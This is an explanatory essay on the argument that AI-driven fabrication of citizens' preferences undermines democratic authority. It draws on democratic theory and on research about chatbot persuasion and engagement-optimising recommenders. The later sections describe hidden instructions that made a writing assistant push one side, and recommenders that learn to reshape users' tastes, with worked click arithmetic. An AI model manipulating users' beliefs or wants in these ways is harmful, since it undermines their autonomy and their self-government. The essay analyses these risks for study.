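# Does AI manipulation of preferences undermine democracy? The argument from fabricated preferences, for and against

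## What does it mean for citizens to govern themselves by their preferences?

In a democracy, the people hold political power, mostly by voting for representatives and sometimes by voting directly on laws. Theories of democracy differ widely, but most give some weight to what citizens want. The "argument from fabricated preferences" is a label for a family of arguments, not one author's thesis. The basic argument is that if the people who direct an AI system can use it to give citizens false beliefs or change what citizens want, the resulting votes reflect the aims of those people rather than the citizens' own.

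The worry is common. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) discussed the risks of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These included highly persuasive political messages that leave voters less able to decide autonomously and in their own interest. They also thought the same systems could give voters accurate, balanced information and help opponents find common ground. Judging the argument requires some background on what a democratic government owes to its citizens' preferences and why people who lose a vote should go along with the result.

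### Why a vote binds the people who lost it

Suppose a city holds a referendum on a hospital tax. Ana votes for it because she believes the tax will fund hospitals and she cares about hospitals. Her neighbour Tomas votes against it. The tax passes, and Tomas has to pay. Why should he accept that, other than because the city can make him?

The usual starting point is a condition set by the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who assumed in *Polyarchy* (1971) that a key characteristic of democracy is the "continuing responsiveness of the government to the preferences of its citizens", considered as political equals. He gave little argument for the condition and used it to describe an ideal, a limiting case like a perfect vacuum, against which real governments can be measured. For a government to stay responsive over time, he thought, citizens need the opportunity to form preferences,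 to make them known to one another and to the government, and to have the government weigh them equally. In a large country, even the opportunity to form preferences requires several things, including freedom of expression, political leaders who may compete for support, and alternative sources of information.

Counting votes comes late in that sequence. Officials can count Ana's and Tomas's votes accurately, and the government can do exactly what the majority asked, but the process may still have failed when people were working out what they wanted. Dahl's third requirement even rules out discounting a preference because of its "source". He presumably meant the person who holds the preference, not the advertisement that produced it. But a government that follows the rule accepts preferences as they are, so any protection for the way people form them has to come earlier.

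Responsiveness alone does not explain why Tomas should pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* distinguishes whether democracy is better than the alternatives from whether citizens have a duty to obey its decisions. Someone can believe that democracy is better and still deny the duty. Philosophers have offered several grounds for it.

One reason to accept the result of a vote is equality. People who share a city disagree about how to run it, and anyone who insists on having their own way is in effect claiming to be dictator over the shared part of life. The moral philosopher Peter Singer described voting as a fair compromise among such claims, since everyone gives up the same amount. Thomas Christiano defends the related view that a citizen who ignores the result, as Tomas would by withholding the tax, takes more than an equal say and treats the others as inferiors.

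Another argument for giving each person an equal voice rests on self-rule. Each person ought to govern their own life, and the city's laws shape that life, so each person should have an equal say in making them. But Tomas did not choose this tax, and taken strictly, the idea seems to require unanimity. Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, gave a partial answer. If Tomas judges the process fairer than any other he can reasonably hope for, then to that extent he lives under a constitution he has freely chosen, even when a particular law goes against him.

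A third ground concerns knowledge. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved that if each voter is more likely than not to pick the correct option, votes sincerely, and votes independently of the others, the probability that the majority is correct approaches certainty as the electorate grows. Tomas would then have reason to suspect that he, not the majority, is mistaken. Critics reply that real voters are not independent, because campaigns persuade many of them at once.

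All of these grounds depend on where the votes came from, though not equally. Condorcet's depends on it most plainly, because if one sender misleads ten thousand voters, their votes all repeat a single error. Self-rule needs the voters' choices to be theirs. Equality is also at risk, because a person who could settle how several thousand others vote would have far more than an equal say, even though Ana and Tomas would still have one vote each and the count would not reveal the influence. Philosophers of democratic authority call this sort of defect an "undercutting" limit, which removes or severely weakens the reasons for obeying a decision, whereas an ordinary objection only weighs against them.

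Dahl gave an example of how members can have equal votes and still lack control. The richest members of an association want to prevail whatever the majority thinks. They cannot get extra votes, so they propose that members may vote only on matters that an executive committee has put on the agenda, and that only the largest property owners may sit on the committee. Everyone can still speak, learn and vote on equal terms, but the owners never lose, because no proposal that would hurt them comes to a vote. Dahl rejected the scheme and made final control of the agenda one of his five criteria for a democratic process. The others are effective participation, equal votes, the inclusion of adults and what he called enlightened understanding.

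The owners in that story control the options. The argument from fabricated preferences concerns someone who leaves the options open and shapes the voters' preferences instead. Dahl's criterion of enlightened understanding covers part of that case, since it requires equal and effective opportunities to learn about the alternative policies and their likely consequences. It protects Ana's opportunity to learn about the tax, but it doesn't address how she came to care about hospitals.

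### Beliefs, preferences and attitudes

A preference is what a person wants or ranks higher. Ana prefers the tax to no tax because she believes it will fund hospitals and she cares about hospitals. Her belief is true or false, and she can check it against the city's budget. Her concern is a want, so no budget could show it to be false.

A simple calculation shows how beliefs and preferences combine in a vote. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the money will reach hospitals, values that outcome at 10 on her own scale, and puts the cost of the tax at 6. The expected benefit is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than 6, so she votes yes. If someone convinces her that the council may well spend the money on roads, and her 90 percent falls to 50, the expected benefit drops to 5 and she votes no. If her belief stays the same but someone brings her to care less about hospitals, so that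 she values the outcome at 6, the expected benefit is 5.4 and she also votes no. Hardly anyone does such sums in a polling booth, but a change in either belief or preference can change her vote, and no one can tell from the ballot which it was.

Economists also distinguish between messages that change beliefs and messages that change preferences. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2010) uses this distinction to separate models of persuasion, and reviews field evidence on messages aimed at consumers, voters, donors and investors. Observed behaviour often fits both kinds of model. In one study in the review, the arrival of Fox News on local cable systems was associated with a rise of about 0.4 percentage points in the Republican vote share between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections. This figure does not show whether viewers had learnt something or had come to want something different.

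When a pollster asks Ana how strongly she supports the tax, the poll measures her attitude, which is a level of support that mixes her beliefs with her wants and can shift with the wording of the question. *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?* (Bartels 2003) includes an example from US national surveys conducted from 1984 to 1986. Between 20 and 25 percent of respondents said the country was spending too little on "welfare", while 63 to 65 percent of other respondents said it was spending too little on "assistance to the poor".

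Wording can affect real votes too. In 1997 Houston voters rejected a ban on affirmative action in city contracting and hiring, by 55 to 45 percent. Polls had suggested that they would approve a ban on discrimination and "preferential treatment", which would have had the same legal effect.

Bartels concluded that citizens have attitudes but not preferences. By preferences he meant a complete and consistent ranking of policies that does not change with how a question is worded. He did not doubt that people have meaningful values and beliefs. So Ana can care steadily about hospitals and still give different answers about a "hospital tax" and a "new charge on households". Some of the welfare gap may come from beliefs, if the word "welfare" makes people picture different recipients, though Bartels thought it strained to look for any difference of substance between the two phrases.

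Even on a milder reading than his, the evidence limits what a survey can establish. If an experimenter finds that a conversation with a chatbot moved support for a policy by several points, the measured change is a change in attitude. Behind it may be a new belief, an altered want, or only a consideration that the person had not had in mind a few minutes earlier. It also makes "fabricated" a harder word to apply, because on some questions there was no single, settled majority beforehand for anyone to replace. (Theorists of democracy disagree about whether there needs to be one.)

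### Democratic agency

The ancient Greeks called self-governing city-states autonomous, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, and autonomy came to be widely understood as a property of persons only in the European Enlightenment. Personal autonomy, in the sense most philosophers now discuss, is the capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and ends, identify those one is really committed to, and live by them despite interference. People have this capacity to different degrees. Theories of autonomy differ over what makes a preference someone's own.

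Democratic agency combines the old sense with the newer one. It is the capacity of citizens, individually and together, to direct their government by judgments and wants that are their own. Citizens can have one part of this without the other. Under a military government, Ana may have thought about hospitals for years and know exactly what she wants, but officials can ignore her. Or she may live in a city that carries out the result of every referendum, but where one firm has supplied most voters with their opinions. Her government is then perfectly responsive to voters, but it is doubtful that the public directs it.

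Dahl connected the two halves through moral responsibility. In his account, morally responsible people adopt principles and act on them only after reflecting and considering the alternatives. But laws bind Ana too, and she can hardly be responsible for decisions she has no power to influence. To govern herself in matters that the whole city decides, she therefore needs a share in collective self-government. Collective self-government seems to depend on personal self-government as well. A majority consists of individual choices, and if few of those choices belong to the people who made them, it is hard to see how the result could belong to the public.

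Dahl admitted that most people cannot meet his standard most of the time. If democratic agency required full reflection from every voter, no electorate would ever have had it, and AI systems would have nothing to undermine. The claim worth examining is therefore that citizens now direct their governments to some extent by their own views, and that AI systems could greatly reduce how much they do.

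### Persuading, deceiving, manipulating and coercing

Suppose a campaign wants Ana to vote against the tax. A canvasser might show her a clause in the measure that lets the council spend the revenue on roads. That is rational persuasion, which changes someone's mind by giving reasons they can inspect and reject. If the canvasser tells her there is such a clause, knowing there isn't, that is deception, which means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief.

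Manipulation works through flaws in someone's reasoning, trickery or pressure. The canvasser might find out that Ana's father died after an operation at the city hospital, and keep bringing up his death until she cannot think about hospital funding without anger. Everything the canvasser says could be true. Coercion can work without changing someone's mind. If Ana's employer threatens to dismiss her unless she votes no, she may comply while still believing and wanting everything she did before.

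Philosophers dispute the exact boundaries, especially those of manipulation. Researchers who measure persuasion often use the word to cover more than giving reasons. DellaVigna and Gentzkow counted any message from a sender with a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour, whether or not it was informative. They excluded only payment, outright coercion and other means that are not messages. All of the canvasser's methods would qualify. So a large measured effect of "persuasion" is not evidence that good reasons produced it.

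International standards for elections cover manipulation as well as threats and bribes. *General Comment No. 25*, the UN Human Rights Committee's 1996 interpretation of the right to vote, calls for voters to form their opinions independently, free of violence, compulsion, inducement or "manipulative interference of any kind". Manipulation is the hardest of these to prevent. A secret ballot greatly weakens the employer's threat, because the employer cannot check how Ana voted, but it doesn't stop anyone from manipulating her preferences before she votes.

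### What a majority shows

Dahl (1988), in *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, observed that an election gives the winner legal authority and shows, at the least, which candidate was the first choice of the largest number of voters. American presidents have long claimed that it also shows that a majority chose the winner because it wanted the winner's policies, a claim Dahl called a myth. After the 1980 election, for example, the incoming vice-president announced mandates for peace, prosperity, hope and several other things on the basis of 50.9 percent of the vote. Such inferences about what voters wanted could be wrong even though the votes were counted correctly.

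A referendum narrows that gap, since the hospital tax is the only thing on the ballot. Suppose the vote is held again with the canvasser at work across the city, and 52 percent reject the tax. Suppose also that one voter in ten began where Ana did and changed sides because of the invented clause, or because someone exploited their grief. Without them, the tax would have passed. The officials counted correctly, the tax is legally defeated, and 52 percent really did prefer on the day to be without it, but it is unclear what a majority produced in this way shows.

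## What is the argument that fabricated preferences undermine democracy?

In the second vote on the hospital tax, one canvassing campaign changed enough minds to defeat it. That might have been luck. The argument from fabricated preferences concerns people who could do the same in vote after vote and get whichever result they wanted. In steps, it runs:

1. Democratic decisions have authority because they answer to citizens' own preferences.
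2. If someone can reliably produce the preferences that a chosen result requires, the decision answers to that person instead.
3. AI systems give someone that ability, or have it themselves.
4. So voting may continue, but self-government does not.

This wording is a reconstruction. Writers have defended parts of the argument for about a century, mostly without separating the steps.

The important word in premise 2 is "reliably". Suppose one company supplies the chatbot that most people in Ana's city use, and the company's owners want the tax to fail. If the chatbot turns a few voters against the tax, the owners have had some influence. They have control only if the tax would still have failed had voters liked it more at the start or had its supporters campaigned harder, and would have passed had the owners wanted it to. In that case, asking the owners what they want would be a better way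 to predict the city's decisions than asking the residents.

Owners with that much control might not have to use it. If the polls already favour them, they can leave voters alone and step in only if the polls turn against them. As the political theorist Steven Lukes (2012) pointed out, power is a capacity, so an agent can have it without exercising it. In a year when the owners do nothing, Ana votes entirely on her own judgment, yet the result stands only because the owners allowed it. Under Premise 2, that decision still answers to the owners. Anyone who finds this hard to accept can restrict the premise to votes in which the owners do step in, and most of the argument still holds.

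Premise 3 also covers systems that nobody is using for political ends. A company might train a system to hold users' attention, and the system might shift their political views because people with certain views stay longer. This would harm self-government, but "fabrication" is a poor word for the shift, since nobody set out to produce preferences that would lead to a chosen political result.

### False beliefs and altered wants

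The chatbot could get Ana to vote no by falsely telling her that a clause diverts the money to roads, or by bringing her to care less about hospitals over months of friendly conversation.

If she believes in the invented clause, her wants haven't changed, and the result frustrates them. She has a complaint that she would recognise as soon as someone showed her the text of the measure. But if she has come to care less about hospitals, the result gives her what she now wants, and reading the text would give her no reason to complain. Her government is being fully responsive, and she might resent being told that she had lost anything. To explain what went wrong, a defender of the argument needs an account of what makes a want someone's own, and philosophers disagree about that. The argument is therefore stronger when it is about beliefs, though its more alarming forms tend to be about wants.

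A campaign can also attach a new policy to people's deepest concerns without changing those concerns. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) imagined a referendum campaign against immigration that sends a retiree a video about threats to pensions and a young environmentalist one about overpopulation. The campaign would change which policy they support, and whether it wrongs them depends largely on whether the videos are accurate.

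### Losing all authority, or some

On the strong version of the argument, a decision that rests on fabricated preferences loses all authority. The supporters of the hospital tax would have no more reason to accept their defeat than if the owners had simply announced the result. On the moderate version, they still have some reason to accept it, because most voters made up their own minds, the officials counted honestly, and the city can vote again.

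The canvassers in the earlier example changed one voter in ten, which turned a 58 to 42 majority for the tax into a 52 to 48 majority against it. The other nine in ten voted as they would have anyway. A defender of the strong version can reply that the canvassers still decided the outcome. In a city split 51 to 49, they would have needed to change only slightly more than one voter in a hundred. The moderate answer is that they could tip the vote only because so many other people had already freely chosen to oppose the tax.

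A finding that chatbots move opinion by a few points could support the moderate version, but the strong version requires evidence of control, including the ability to overcome a large majority or an energetic opponent. Every campaign misleads somebody, so on the moderate version every election has presumably already lost a little authority. The moderate version is therefore interesting only if AI systems make that loss much larger.

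### The idea before AI

The American journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), in *Public Opinion*, wrote of the "manufacture of consent". He thought psychological research and modern communications had greatly improved this very old art. In his description, a leader first wins the public's trust by voicing a feeling it already has, such as anger about high prices, and then presents a plan. The same feeling can support different plans, provided that people can connect the two. Prudent leaders also confide in some of their followers, to make them "feel that they have freely willed the result".

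Leaders also control which facts reach the public. During the First World War, France never published its casualty lists, and Britain, America and Germany released news of losses in big battles gradually so that people would not take in the total at once.

Lippmann, however, only partly supports the argument. He thought leaders could produce consent, but he did not believe that they were replacing a will the public already had. He thought that on most large questions the public has feelings that favour no particular policy, and he dismissed as a dogma the idea that people spontaneously possess the knowledge needed to govern.

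Six years later, Edward Bernays's *Propaganda* (1928) described the same practice and recommended it. Bernays wrote that an "invisible government" of people who understood the public mind truly ruled the country, and that democracy needed it because no voter could study every question. He thought a capable politician could use propaganda to "mold and form the will of the people". For example, before arguing for lower tariffs on the radio, a candidate should stage exhibitions in twenty cities showing what tariffs cost, and perhaps have prominent men boycott wool and wear cotton suits to important functions. Listeners would then already be asking the question his speech was meant to answer.

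Bernays was a publicist praising his own trade, so his account of its power deserves some suspicion. He also said that the invisible governors worked in open competition and often did not know who the others were, which is quite different from one person choosing the result.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter turned these observations against democratic theory. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he argued that interested groups can shape and, within wide limits, even create what people call the will of the people. He concluded that what we find in politics is largely "not a genuine but a manufactured will", which results from the political process instead of driving it. This comes close to premise 2, although he had in mind many competing groups, not a single controller.

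His explanation was that experience does little to correct voters. Advertisers can't keep a bad cigarette selling forever with a picture of a pretty girl, because smokers eventually notice that it's bad. The public usually can't try out a major political decision without much loss, and even afterwards the effects are hard to interpret. He also thought facts offered little protection, because the political information that reaches people is nearly always selective. He called selective information, even when correct, an attempt to lie by speaking the truth.

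By the same reasoning, a manipulator should find it hard to shape Tomas's view of the hospital tax. The tax is local and costs him money, and Schumpeter thought people had more definite wills on both sorts of question. He conceded in a footnote that genuine wants are themselves partly the result of past propaganda, and that the line between genuine and manufactured will is hard to draw. He relied on the obvious cases, and went on to define democracy as a competition for votes, which does not require a genuine popular will.

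In *Power*, first published in 1974, Lukes criticised political scientists who looked for power only in open conflicts, where one side visibly gets its way. Others had added control of the agenda, which is what the rich members had in Dahl's story about the association. Lukes thought both groups had missed the most effective way to use power, which is to stop conflict from arising by getting people to "have the desires you want them to have". Dahl's own work supports him on this, since Dahl had written in 1961 that leaders "also shape preferences". If desires can be shaped in this way, a lack of complaints does not show that everybody agrees.

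Lukes's claim differs from the argument from fabricated preferences in two ways. First, he held that someone exercises power over others by affecting them contrary to their interests, so he had to say what people's real interests are, even when they don't recognise them. Premise 2 doesn't require an account of real interests. If the chatbot's owners defeated a tax that really was bad for Ana, the decision would still have been theirs. Second, Lukes allowed for power that works through institutions and customs without anyone exercising it deliberately, whereas fabrication involves someone who intends a particular result.

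### Consent to the persuader

Imagine that residents become uneasy about the chatbot company, and the council holds a vote on whether the company's system may keep discussing politics. The system discusses the vote with residents, and 70 percent vote to let it continue. Normally that would settle the matter, since people can agree to let others have power. But here the company's power over opinion may have produced the consent that would justify that power.

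The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a principle for cases like this. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, states that a coercive power should not itself produce people's acceptance of the justification for that power. Glen Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, discusses Williams's test, which is to ask whether people would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force.

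Williams was writing about coercion, and the company hasn't forced anyone to do anything, but it seems natural to extend his argument to this case. One can ask whether residents would have approved if the system had said nothing about the vote. A council could even require the system to stay silent for several months before the vote, although that would not undo its effects from earlier years.

Dahl's partial answer to Tomas has the same problem, because the company could also produce Tomas's judgment that the process is fairer than the alternatives.

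People's consent cannot by itself rule out that someone produced it, but this does not show that anyone did. A critic can easily abuse this point by treating every sign of public approval as further proof of manipulation. Lukes saw this danger and insisted that claims about people's real interests must rest on hypotheses that evidence could refute. The critic of the chatbot company likewise needs evidence, such as records of what the system told people or a comparison with residents who never used it.

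### What AI is supposed to add

Bernays reported Emily Newell Blair's estimate of what persuasion cost in the 1920s. After five days on a speaking tour with a US senator, she estimated that they had addressed at most 1,105 people whose votes might have changed, at a cost of $15.27 each.

*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023), written when GPT-4 was new, makes an early case that AI changes this arithmetic. Burtell and Woodside expected that talking to people would in many cases cost less for an AI system than for a human, and thought this would allow personal persuasion on a large scale. A campaign could approach millions of people at once, perhaps faster than political institutions could respond, without having to win over some first and wait for them to convince others.

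A further difference is that AI can hold a conversation. Bernays wanted campaigns to adapt their emotional appeals to the many groups that make up the public. A chatbot can answer Ana's particular objection, and can keep replying to her without tiring. Burtell and Woodside cited the Chinese companion chatbot Xiaoice, whose sessions averaged 23 turns according to an in-house study, against nine for text conversations between humans. This shows that people will talk to a machine at length, but not that it can change their politics. Their political example was hypothetical. In it, a user's virtual romantic partner asks what the user thought of a televised debate, then steers the conversation towards doubts about one candidate.

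Constant adjustment matters most for premise 2. An AI system can draft many replies, send the one it predicts will persuade best, and use what it has learnt from earlier conversations with other people. A persuader who can keep changing approach until something works is closer to having control than one who prints a poster. But adjustment requires some measure of success, which is hard to get in practice. The system has access to what Ana types but not to how she votes, because the ballot is secret, and Bartels's evidence suggests that what people say they support can change with the wording of the question.

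Burtell and Woodside also suggested that AI systems might persuade less well than people, because the systems have no body or first-hand experience and users may distrust them or the companies behind them. They warned that if AI systems did become strong persuaders, people's beliefs might come to depend on the few humans who administer the systems, or on the systems' own incentives. For instance, people might acquire beliefs that make them more predictable or more profitable customers. This was a forecast, and the paper included no measurements of how far such systems move political views. Most of the relevant experiments have since tried to measure this.

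Altman imagined where this could lead in a European country in 2029. A group with opaque funding uses AI to draft a citizens' initiative for mass deportations, organise the collection of signatures, and fill online forums with invented supporters. The measure passes with 58 percent of the vote. Citizens proposed the law and voted for it, so the procedure worked as its designers intended, but Altman doubted that the result was a triumph of democracy. Besides the altered preferences, he was concerned that if each voter receives a different private message, there is no common debate in which opponents can answer.

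### Nudges, and a Socratic alternative

The argument applies even to well-meant influence, which concerned the philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025) in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*. A nudge changes what people do without changing which options they have. For example, an employer might enrol staff in a pension plan by default and let them opt out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended nudges as compatible with freedom, provided that officials are open about them and avoid manipulation.

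Koralus thought this defence would fail if people came to make most of their decisions with help from centrally controlled AI systems. Older nudges were few and visible to everyone. AI systems could nudge people on almost any decision and tailor each nudge to the person, so no two people would see the same thing and the public could not identify a policy to object to. He called the likely result a kind of "soft totalitarianism". Such systems could also shape the standards by which people judge their choices, including the choice to keep using the systems, so the same circularity arises.

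However, the evidence on nudges is mixed, as Koralus acknowledged. Framing effects large enough to matter are hard to find, and he cited a study that found no evidence that nudging works after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. This helps his case against defenders of nudges, but it weakens the claim that nudges would be dangerous on a larger scale, unless AI makes them much more effective.

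He thought refusing help was not a solution, because people who face too many complicated choices lose the ability to act effectively. He proposed building AI systems modeled on a good philosophy tutor, who raises the questions a student has overlooked and leaves the student to answer them. He called the aim erotetic equilibrium, meaning a judgment that would stay the same if the person considered an appropriate range of further questions. His example of a choice without it is someone in a hurry who orders food because an app announces what is most popular nearby. The choice is driven by a fear of missing out and would not survive much reflection.

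On this model the chatbot would ask Ana whether she had read the measure and what she wanted the city to spend money on. If she still voted no after thinking it over, the vote would be hers, even though the questions came from a machine. The model's weak point is deciding which questions are "appropriate". Koralus admitted that no one can finally settle this, and that the tutor's own opinions guide which questions come up. A system that always asked about waste and never about waiting lists could steer Ana considerably without asserting anything. He therefore required that the system itself aim at the truth and at helping users reach stable judgments of their own, and he wanted strong privacy and user control. Ana would find it very hard to check whether a company's system really has those aims.

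### How each premise could fail

Premise 1 would be false if votes had authority regardless of whose preferences they expressed. Ingham (2016), in *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, argues that the people could have some control over policy even if citizens are apathetic, ignorant and suggestible. *Democracy Before, In, and After Schumpeter* accepts that preferences are too easy to manipulate for the classical ideal of a common will, but looks for popular control in constitutional limits and in people's ability to contest what the government does. Appealing to fair procedure may not answer the argument, though, because someone who can produce other people's votes has more than an equal say.

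Premise 2 fails only if someone can produce a preference without taking over the decision that follows from it. Good arguments may do this. Lukes was inclined to say both that rational persuasion is a form of power, because it causes people to think what they otherwise would not, and that it isn't, because they accept the reasons for themselves. Schumpeter regarded the desire for shoes as genuine even though shoemakers' advertising had helped shape it. Friedrich Hayek later objected to John Kenneth Galbraith that producers who influence wants do not necessarily determine them.

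Premise 3 would be false if AI systems' effects on political views were small, brief or impossible to steer, or if rival systems cancelled one another out. Large effects would not be enough to establish it either, because someone can have great influence with little control over the result. Burtell and Woodside recalled that Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* to win support for socialism but instead led the public to demand food safety standards. He might have come closer to what he wanted if he could have watched each reader's reaction and rewritten the next page to suit. Premise 3 depends largely on whether AI systems can do that with voters.

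## How can an AI system change what people want?

The simplest way is for someone to tell a chatbot which side to take. A company that runs a chatbot can add written instructions to every conversation that users usually don't see. The owners in Ana's city could instruct their chatbot to raise doubts about the hospital tax whenever a resident mentions the council.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) described building a writing assistant that favoured one side of the question of whether social media is good for society. It used GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. For each suggestion, their software put a hidden line before the user's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good (or bad). When a user argued firmly for the other side, the suggestions began to follow the user, so the researchers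 added a second hidden line just before the user's latest sentence. Raters then judged that the model took the intended side in 86 percent of the full sentences it suggested, and in 62 percent of cases where it only finished a sentence the user had begun.

Developers have since made models follow instructions more closely. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger broke their instructions less often over successive versions, with the rate falling from 26.6 percent to 5.8 percent. Getting a system to argue for a chosen side is therefore easy and fairly reliable, though its arguments may not convince anyone.

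### What someone might do with cheap persuasion

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, used a mathematical model to show why a group that could shape opinion might prefer it to be nearly evenly split rather than as favorable as possible to the group's own policy.

In the model, a ruling elite chooses between two policies in each period. Its preference depends on circumstances, and it can't be sure which policy it will prefer next time. It also chooses how far to shift the share of the public that supports each policy. It needs a majority to enact a policy (at exactly 50 percent it may pick either), and persuasion costs money, with the cost rising faster than the size of the shift. Opinion then stays where the elite left it until someone pays to move it again.

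As an invented example, suppose that getting its way on a decision is worth 10 to the elite, and that moving a share *x* of the public costs 1,000*x*². Moving 10% of the public then costs 1,000 × 0.1² = 10, so the elite would never pay to move more than 10% for a single decision.

Now suppose the chatbot's owners favour the hospital tax this year, and 58 percent of residents support it, so it would pass without the owners' help. There is an even chance that the owners will want to repeal the tax next year. Lowering support from 58 to 50 percent would then cost them 6.4, so their expected cost is 3.2. If they instead spend 0.9 this year to lower support to 55 percent, the tax still passes, and a repeal would cost only 2.5, or 1.25 in expectation. Their total expected cost falls to 2.15, so they benefit from making the tax less popular even while they favour it.

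Kunievsky proved that a single elite in this position never gains by moving opinion away from an even split, and called the result a "polarization pull". "Polarization" is a little misleading, since it refers here only to how close the two sides are in number. The public could be evenly split without hostility or extreme views.

Cheaper persuasion gives the owners more incentive to shift opinion. If the cost in the example falls to a quarter of its original level, they can afford to move opinion 20 points for the same prize. They would have left a 68 percent majority alone at the original cost, but now they start to reduce it. Kunievsky proved that lower costs lead to larger shifts, but the proof holds the value of future periods fixed while the current cost falls. Numerical solutions that recalculate the future value also indicate larger shifts.

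Kunievsky also considered two elites that always want opposite policies and take turns in power. An even split is then risky, because the rival can win a majority at little cost. The elite in power may prefer a "semi-lock", a majority just large enough that overturning it would cost the rival more than it is worth. In the example, that majority would be 60 percent at the original cost and 70 percent at a quarter of that cost. If the cost fell below 40*x*², a rival could gain by overturning even unanimous support. Kunievsky proved the semi-lock result for a game of two periods. For longer rivalries there are only numerical solutions, in which broad majorities can persist when costs are high, but the public moves to an even split when costs are low.

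All of this is theory. Kunievsky assumed that persuasion works and used no data on actual elites or voters. In the model, only the elite in power can move opinion, and nobody argues back. A close election would not be evidence for the model, since two parties honestly competing for the same voters can also produce one. But if the model is even roughly right, people could control opinion without producing the lopsided results that might expose them, and voters might take the close results as a sign that their votes matter more than ever.

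### When changing the user pays

An AI system can change what its users want even if nobody chose a political result. A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees. Some developers train such systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries different actions, receives a numerical reward, such as a count of clicks, and adjusts its behavior to increase that reward. If the reward covers many sessions, the system can sometimes increase it by changing what the user likes.

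Suppose a user likes content A and clicks on it an average of 0.5 times a session. The user clicks on content B only 0.3 times a session at first, but after ten sessions of B their taste changes and the average rises to 0.8. Over 100 sessions, showing only A produces 50 clicks. Showing only B produces 10 × 0.3 = 3 clicks in the first ten sessions and 90 × 0.8 = 72 in the remaining 90, for a total of 75.

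The shift produces more clicks only if the user stays long enough. After *n* sessions, B has received 3 + 0.8(*n* − 10) clicks and A would have received 0.5*n*, so B comes out ahead after about 17 sessions. A system that looks only one session ahead never makes the change, because it compares 0.5 clicks with 0.3. If a system gives each session 10 percent less weight than the one before, B never catches up, but it eventually does if the reduction is 5 percent.

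An AI system can learn to change users' tastes without a theory of human taste. Suppose some users happen to see a run of angry posts about the city council instead of dull reporting on the city budget, and they click more afterwards. Training then reinforces whatever the system showed them before the extra clicks. Users' politics may change along with their taste.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) gave a general account of this problem in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, *u*ₜ, and the item the user picks as another list, *x*ₜ. The user's engagement, *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ, is the sum of the products of matching entries, and it is high when the item suits the user. The recommender offers a selection of items, and the user is more likely to pick those that suit them. The user's internal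 state, which includes their preferences, then changes in a way that depends on its previous value and on the selection.

A long-horizon system optimises for total engagement over many steps, regardless of how the user's preferences came about. Carroll and colleagues pointed out that such a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well, as long as the user stayed engaged. They used the term "preference shift" for a change in what a user wants caused by the system's outputs.

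To see what such systems would do, they simulated users whose preferences started close together. They made users with certain preferences choose more predictably, so that these users were easier to satisfy. A long-horizon recommender drove the users' preferences into one narrow region. A recommender that looked one step ahead moved them the same way, though less. This qualifies the clicks example. A short-sighted system will not show content that gets fewer clicks today in order to change the user for later, but it can still change the user if the content that gets the most clicks today happens to have that effect.

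### Safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues proposed listing some changes in taste that seem harmless, which they called "safe shifts", and treating large departures from them as suspect. They didn't try to say which changes are good. One crude candidate for a safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the change that would happen if the recommender showed items at random, which they used as a stand-in for how preferences would develop naturally.

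The test compares how much the user values the items with how much they would have valued the same items if their preferences had changed only in a safe way. The gap is the expected sum over time of *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ − *u*ₜˢᵃᶠᵉ · *x*ₜ. With their original taste, the user in the clicks example would click on B only 0.3 times a session, so by that standard 100 sessions of B are worth 30 clicks, while 100 sessions of A are worth 50.

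The designers can add such scores to what the system is trained to maximise, but the result depends on how the scores are weighted. If the system adds actual clicks to clicks by the original taste, B still wins, by 75 + 30 = 105 to 50 + 50 = 100. Carroll and colleagues gave equal weight to three scores: actual engagement, engagement by initial preferences, and engagement by "natural" preferences. If the user's taste would not have changed naturally, the last two scores are equal, and A wins by 150 to 135.

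In the paper's simulation, the ordinary long-horizon system scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for the one-step system. But the items it led users to choose were worth −0.08 by their initial preferences, against 1.99 for the one-step system. Training the long-horizon system with the extra scores raised the value by initial preferences to 6.21 but lowered engagement to 5.28. The paper calls the loss of engagement slight, but it is almost 30 percent and leaves engagement lower than under the one-step system. A company that depends on engagement would have a strong reason not to adopt the retrained system.

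Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that they had chosen a setting in which a long-horizon system would manipulate users, and that real people's preferences may change in more complicated ways. The random feed is also a weak standard for what is natural, because it reflects whatever people happen to post. Neither standard accounts for meta-preferences, which are users' preferences about how their preferences may change.

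Someone could also use the same kind of training for openly political ends. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) simulated recommenders with rewards designed to encourage them to shift users' political beliefs. Sparr did not aim to show that anyone was doing this, or that the methods of the time could do it to real people.

### Training chatbots on users' approval

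That work was mostly about feeds. Developers had usually trained chatbots on ratings from paid annotators, but some have since also used ratings from users, which are free and plentiful.

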